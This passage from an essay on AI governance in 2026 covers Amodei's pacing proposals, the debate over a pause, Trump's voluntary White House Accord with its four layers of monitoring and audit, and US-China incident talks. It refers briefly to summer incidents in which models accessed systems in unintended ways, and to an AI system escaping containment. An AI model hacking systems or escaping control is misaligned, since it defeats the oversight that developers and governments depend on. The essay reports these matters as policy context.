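- embedded evaluators
- speed limits to prevent fully self-improving AI
- pacing of the most advanced models

He argued that states should remain free to go further in most areas, and that obeying the law should not protect a company from being sued. A company that wanted to use voluntary promises to prevent stricter rules would have asked for the opposite on both points. The proposals could still serve Anthropic's interests, since it already does much of what they would require and some of its rivals do not. The sceptics' case is strongest when a pledge places no burden on the company and outsiders cannot check it, and it weakens as companies accept inspectors, lawsuits and delays.

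Others thought Amodei had asked for too little. Amodei continued to call a pause "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might build advanced AI first. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, wants the United States to pause AI research and development as soon as possible and use the time to seek a deal with China. The two disagree mainly about how long safety will take. In September Amodei thought an extra year or two, which the American lead over China might allow, could greatly reduce the risk. Lifland thinks safety will take many years, far longer than the American lead, and that slowing down at home therefore can't be enough.

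### Trump, the accord and a new word

President Trump's government had already moved some way towards oversight in June, when he signed an order on reviewing the most advanced models. Fortune (2026) reports that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google all welcomed the order. But Trump rejected the September call to slow down. He said "Whoever wins AI wins" and that the only guardrail AI needed was a strong and smart president.

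On 29 September he nevertheless signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with the heads of Google, Anthropic, Meta, xAI and Nvidia and the president of OpenAI. Each company promised four layers of control, according to Republic World's *'Morally Binding' But Voluntary*:

1. internal monitoring of its models' abilities and alignment
2. an internal team to check that the monitoring works
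3. an independent outside auditor or evaluator
4. an independent committee of the board to oversee the rest

The signatories promised that models would not "hack or access technical systems in unintended ways". This promise was a direct response to the summer's incidents, and it is the most modest form of the frame's concern with control. The accord contains no promise about pace, so Trump could sign it without changing his mind about slowing down. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summarised its terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves". Zuckerberg, who had seen no need for a joint slowdown, called the accord a significant positive step.

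The document runs to one page and creates no enforceable duty. Business Standard's *US AI accord* points out that it also leaves each company to find its own auditor and does not specify how to test a model. The signatories conceded that "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations" later. The Standard's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* reports that, at the meeting on 3 December, the companies agreed to hire an auditor by the end of the year and to aim for a meeting of the board committee by 31 January 2027. They will coordinate through the Frontier Model Forum, according to Folha de Pernambuco's *EUA*, so the industry's own association will help work out the standards.

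On the day of the accord, Trump also ordered federal agencies to write "Super Intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence" wherever the law allowed. The White House meant it as praise, although Bostrom had made the word a warning. The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* quotes the White House's explanation that the old name no longer fit American technology, which amplified "human ingenuity" and unlocked creativity.

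The government had thus adopted the frame's most famous word, "superintelligence", with almost none of its meaning. This may even make campaigning harder. The Superintelligence Statement of 2025 called for a ban on systems that did not yet exist, but if an agency calls the chatbot that drafts its letters "Super Intelligence", people may mistake the proposal for a ban on that chatbot.

### One dialogue with two names

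On 23 September Altman and Amodei briefed the UN Security Council. The month's main diplomatic result was an agreement between the United States and China, made during Xi Jinping's state visit to Washington, to hold a dialogue and open a channel for reporting AI incidents. IANS's *US AI primacy strategy faces oversight gap* adds that official talks on AI had resumed in May, the first since 2024.

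American officials called the new talks the Super Intelligence Dialogue. The Chinese statement called them the China-U.S. AI Dialogue, although Beijing said it valued Washington's use of the other term. The two names let each government describe the talks in its own terms, and both had reason to avoid a shared account of the danger. The Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper, had attacked Amodei's essay as an attempt to hold back China's AI. That reading was hostile, but it had some basis in his support for chip controls. A reporting channel can work without agreement on the danger, because the official who answers needs to know which system has escaped and how to contain it.

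The table places the year's main events on the four-stage scale. The third column shows which part of the frame each event took up.

| Date in 2026 | Event | What it took up | Stage |
|---|---|---|---|
| June | OpenAI and Anthropic call for the means to slow down | Loss of control, and slowing as a remedy | Endorsement |
| 28 July | Staff publish their letter, and both companies endorse it | The same | Endorsement |
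| August and September | OpenAI and Anthropic pause some work | Control of particular models | Temporary action, short of an institution |
| From September | Both companies begin to admit outside evaluators | Control, with outside checks | Institution |
| 23 September | Two chief executives brief the Security Council | AI risk in general | Awareness |
| Late September | The United States and China agree on talks and an incident channel | AI incidents | Institution, as a promise |
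| 29 September | Trump signs the accord | Control of particular models | Endorsement |
| 29 September | Trump orders agencies to write "Super Intelligence" | The word alone | None |
| 3 December | Companies accept dates for auditors and board committees | Control of particular models | Institution, as a promise |

None of these steps gave an American court anything new to enforce. Of the three state laws on catastrophic risk, California's was still the only one in force in December 2026.
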